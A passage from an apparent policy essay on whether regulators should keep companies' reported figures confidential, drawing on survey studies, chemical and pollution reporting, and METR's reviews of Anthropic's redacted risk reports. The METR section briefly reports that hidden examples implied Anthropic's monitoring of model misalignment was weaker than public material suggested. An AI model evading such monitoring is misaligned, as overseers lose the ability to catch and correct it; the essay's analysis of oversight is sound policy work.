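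The planned national survey, Form EIA-872, won't isolate the effect of confidentiality either. If more companies respond than did in the pilots, it will be hard to tell whether they did so because of the confidentiality pledge or because they were legally required to. EIA could test this by varying the pledge's wording in a small trial before the survey starts.

A compulsory survey also gives companies a reason to fight it. In early 2024, EIA used emergency powers to demand electricity data from cryptocurrency miners. An industry group and a mining company sued, and a federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey. EIA then agreed to abandon it and destroy the answers it had received. The lawsuit was largely about whether there was a real emergency, but companies will have more reason to bring such cases if they fear what the agency might do with their figures.

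### What studies of secrecy promises found

The best experiments concern people rather than companies. In 1995 the survey researchers Eleanor Singer, Dawn Von Thurn and Esther Miller combined the results of earlier experiments on confidentiality promises. The promises made people somewhat more willing to answer sensitive questions but made little difference for ordinary ones. In an experiment published in 1992, Singer and two other colleagues found that an elaborate promise could even put people off, apparently because it made them expect intrusive questions.

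The second result may not apply to companies, because a developer's lawyers will know that a question is sensitive without any hint from the form. The first probably does apply, so a promise of secrecy would likely matter a good deal for a question about a cluster planned for next year and very little for one about last year's water bill.

A US programme for protecting critical infrastructure shows that secrecy by itself can produce little reporting. In 2002 Congress offered strong protection to companies that volunteered information about weaknesses in infrastructure such as power plants and pipelines. The information was exempt from FOIA, nobody could use it directly against the company in a civil lawsuit, and an official who leaked it could go to prison. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audited the programme in 2006, about two years after it opened, the programme had received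 only about 290 submissions.

The auditors found that the government still had to explain what information it needed, how it would use the information, who would see it, and what companies would gain from sharing it. Better secrecy could improve companies' trust, but a company that gains nothing from describing its weaknesses has little reason to do so, however safe the information would be.

Chemical companies, by contrast, had to report and could claim secrecy with little burden. In 2005 GAO found that about 95% of companies' notices to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about new chemicals contained some information the company called confidential. The EPA challenged only about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those.

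The EPA picked claims that looked doubtful, so one can't conclude that nearly all confidentiality claims were baseless. But companies that needed the secrecy would presumably have defended it more often. The excess secrecy also often kept state officials from getting data they wanted for their own health and environmental work. Since Congress changed the law in 2016, companies have had to justify most claims when they make them, and most claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again.

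The chemical law got companies to hand over information they would not have published. But in its audits, GAO counted submissions and confidentiality claims and did not test whether the information was true.

### Are the answers accurate?

Few studies examine the accuracy of reported figures, probably because checking a figure requires a second source for it. Schmidt and Joyner reported that the European Commission considered only 80% of the data in its database accurate and reliable. If the errors were spread evenly across the sites that reported, the EU had reliable figures for only about 29% of eligible data centres.

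Even accurate answers can mislead if the companies that give them are unusual. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Les énergies renouvelables représentent 87% de l'énergie consommée* presented the database's average as a headline figure for all of the EU's data centres. But the 87% covers only the sites that reported, and operators with clean power have more reason to report. If the sites that didn't report used as much energy on average as those that did, but got only half of it from renewable sources, the true share would be about 63%. The Green Web Foundation, which tracks the sustainability of online services, still thinks the EU's data are probably the most complete published so far.

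Two water totals from the Texas utility commission are hard to reconcile. In its survey, 81 facilities reported a total intake of nearly 1.3 billion gallons. The commission also compared cooling systems at 57 facilities, which together used about 37 million gallons. If all 57 were among the 81, the other 24 must have taken in more than 50 million gallons each on average. That is possible, since Google's site in Oregon used 355 million gallons in 2021. But a few operators might have used the wrong units, or the two totals might measure different things. An outsider would need the individual answers to find out. The commission's analyst called the comparison of cooling systems directional rather than definitive.

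The water board can more easily check the answers it receives. Of the sites that responded, 98% bought their water from public systems, according to Texas Public Radio's *Most data centers won't share data about water use with Texas lawmakers*. The board also surveys those systems and uses municipal sales records to fill gaps when a data centre doesn't respond. It could use the same records to find false answers without publishing anything about individual data centres.

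Confidential surveys can still contain large errors. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers about workplace injuries and keeps individual companies' answers private. In 2006, Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues compared the survey's results for Michigan with several other sources, including workers' compensation claims, and estimated that the survey missed up to 68% of work-related injuries and illnesses. Confidentiality probably did not cause the undercount. Employers took their answers from injury logs that safety inspectors could also read, so keeping the survey answers private did little to remove the incentive to leave injuries out of the logs. The same problem could arise if AI developers give a statistical agency figures from records that a safety regulator can demand.

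Publication doesn't guarantee accuracy either. US factories have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public inventory. In a 2006 study, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared these reports with readings from air monitors. For some chemicals, companies reported large falls in emissions that didn't appear in the monitor readings. The pattern of digits in the reports on lead and nitric acid also looked suspicious. Some companies may have understated their emissions because the public would see the figures. But the researchers could make the comparison only because the reports were public.

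A third study suggests that checking reports without publishing them can also make them more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution for the regulator. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned some factories an auditor paid from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In results published in 2013, these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. The factories then reduced their pollution. The regulator got this result without publishing the readings, but it needed auditors who no longer depended on the factory for their fees.

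### What METR found behind Anthropic's redactions

The evidence on frontier AI developers comes mostly from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR is not a regulator and can't demand documents or fine anyone, so it sees only what a company agrees to show it.

METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the models, and its summary of the results counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. It agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared later, and it judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. An official who read only Anthropic's summary would have had no reason to doubt the count.

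Anthropic published another risk report in August, with some material removed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

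This is good evidence that a company will put unflattering details in a confidential document that it leaves out of the public one. It also shows why someone outside the company needs to read the confidential version. A reader of the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every sentence in the report was true.

The public and private versions of the same report differed similarly on the pace of research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public statement was accurate if one takes the central estimate literally, but a reader would hardly have guessed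 how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR got its most detailed look at compute data that autumn. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data that included training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as before, and thought AI caused most of the current speed-up.

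Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table describing which evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much of the argument they are taking on trust, but they can't check the analysis.

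Developers might be less open with a regulator than Anthropic was with METR. Anthropic invited METR in and knew that METR couldn't fine it. The AI Office can demand the same records, but a developer's lawyers would probably check each answer first for anything that could support a fine. Promising to keep the answers from rivals would not remove the worry about fines.

### How the value of the figure changes the answer

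The case for secrecy is strongest when the regulator needs detail. A developer might give officials an hourly power log, a plan for its next cluster or an account of failed training runs if nobody else will see them. If it expected publication, it would probably disclose only what the law required. The difference between Anthropic's two reports fits this argument well.

Those who favour openness can point out that most of the people able to spot a mistake are not officials. DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model, for example, imply a realistic chip speed. If DeepSeek had greatly understated the chip-hours, the implied speed would have been unrealistically high, and chip specialists around the world could have noticed. A regulator with a small staff might miss the same error in a confidential file.

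Which argument wins depends partly on why a company would misreport. The comparison at the start of this section assumed that it fears only a leak. A developer might also gain from a false answer, for example by staying below a threshold and avoiding the costs of regulation. If that gain is G, the company reports truthfully when:

qL + G < dF

Secrecy reduces q but has no effect on G. It may also reduce d, because fewer people can check the answer.

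Suppose the gain from misreporting is €10 million and the fine is €300 million. The regulator alone has a 3% chance of detecting a false answer, which rises to 6% if outsiders can read the figure. The table compares a figure whose release would cost the company €200 million, such as the plan for a new cluster, with one whose release would cost €5 million, such as the FLOP total of an older model. The risk of a leak is again 2%, even if outside reviewers bound to secrecy see the figure.

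| Figure and who sees it | Expected cost of telling the truth | Expected fine for misreporting | Does the company report truthfully? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster plan, regulator only | €14 million | €9 million | No |
| Cluster plan, published | €210 million | €18 million | No |
| Cluster plan, regulator and outside reviewers | €14 million | €18 million | Yes |
| Old FLOP total, regulator only | €10.1 million | €9 million | No |
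| Old FLOP total, published | €15 million | €18 million | Yes |
| Old FLOP total, regulator and outside reviewers | €10.1 million | €18 million | Yes |

I chose these numbers to show how the trade-off works, and different ones would change the results.

With a 5% chance of detection, for instance, the regulator could get a truthful answer about both figures without outside help. Publishing the cluster plan, however, would produce a truthful answer only if the chance of detection were above 70%.

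The reviewers do well in both cases partly because the example assumes they find as many errors as the public would. A handful of experts may find fewer, especially of the errors that a neighbour or supplier would recognise at once. Reviewers also need to be independent of the company. METR depended on Anthropic for access, and the auditors in Gujarat became much more honest once the factories stopped choosing and paying them. The Commission can avoid part of this problem because it appoints its own outside experts under the AI Act.
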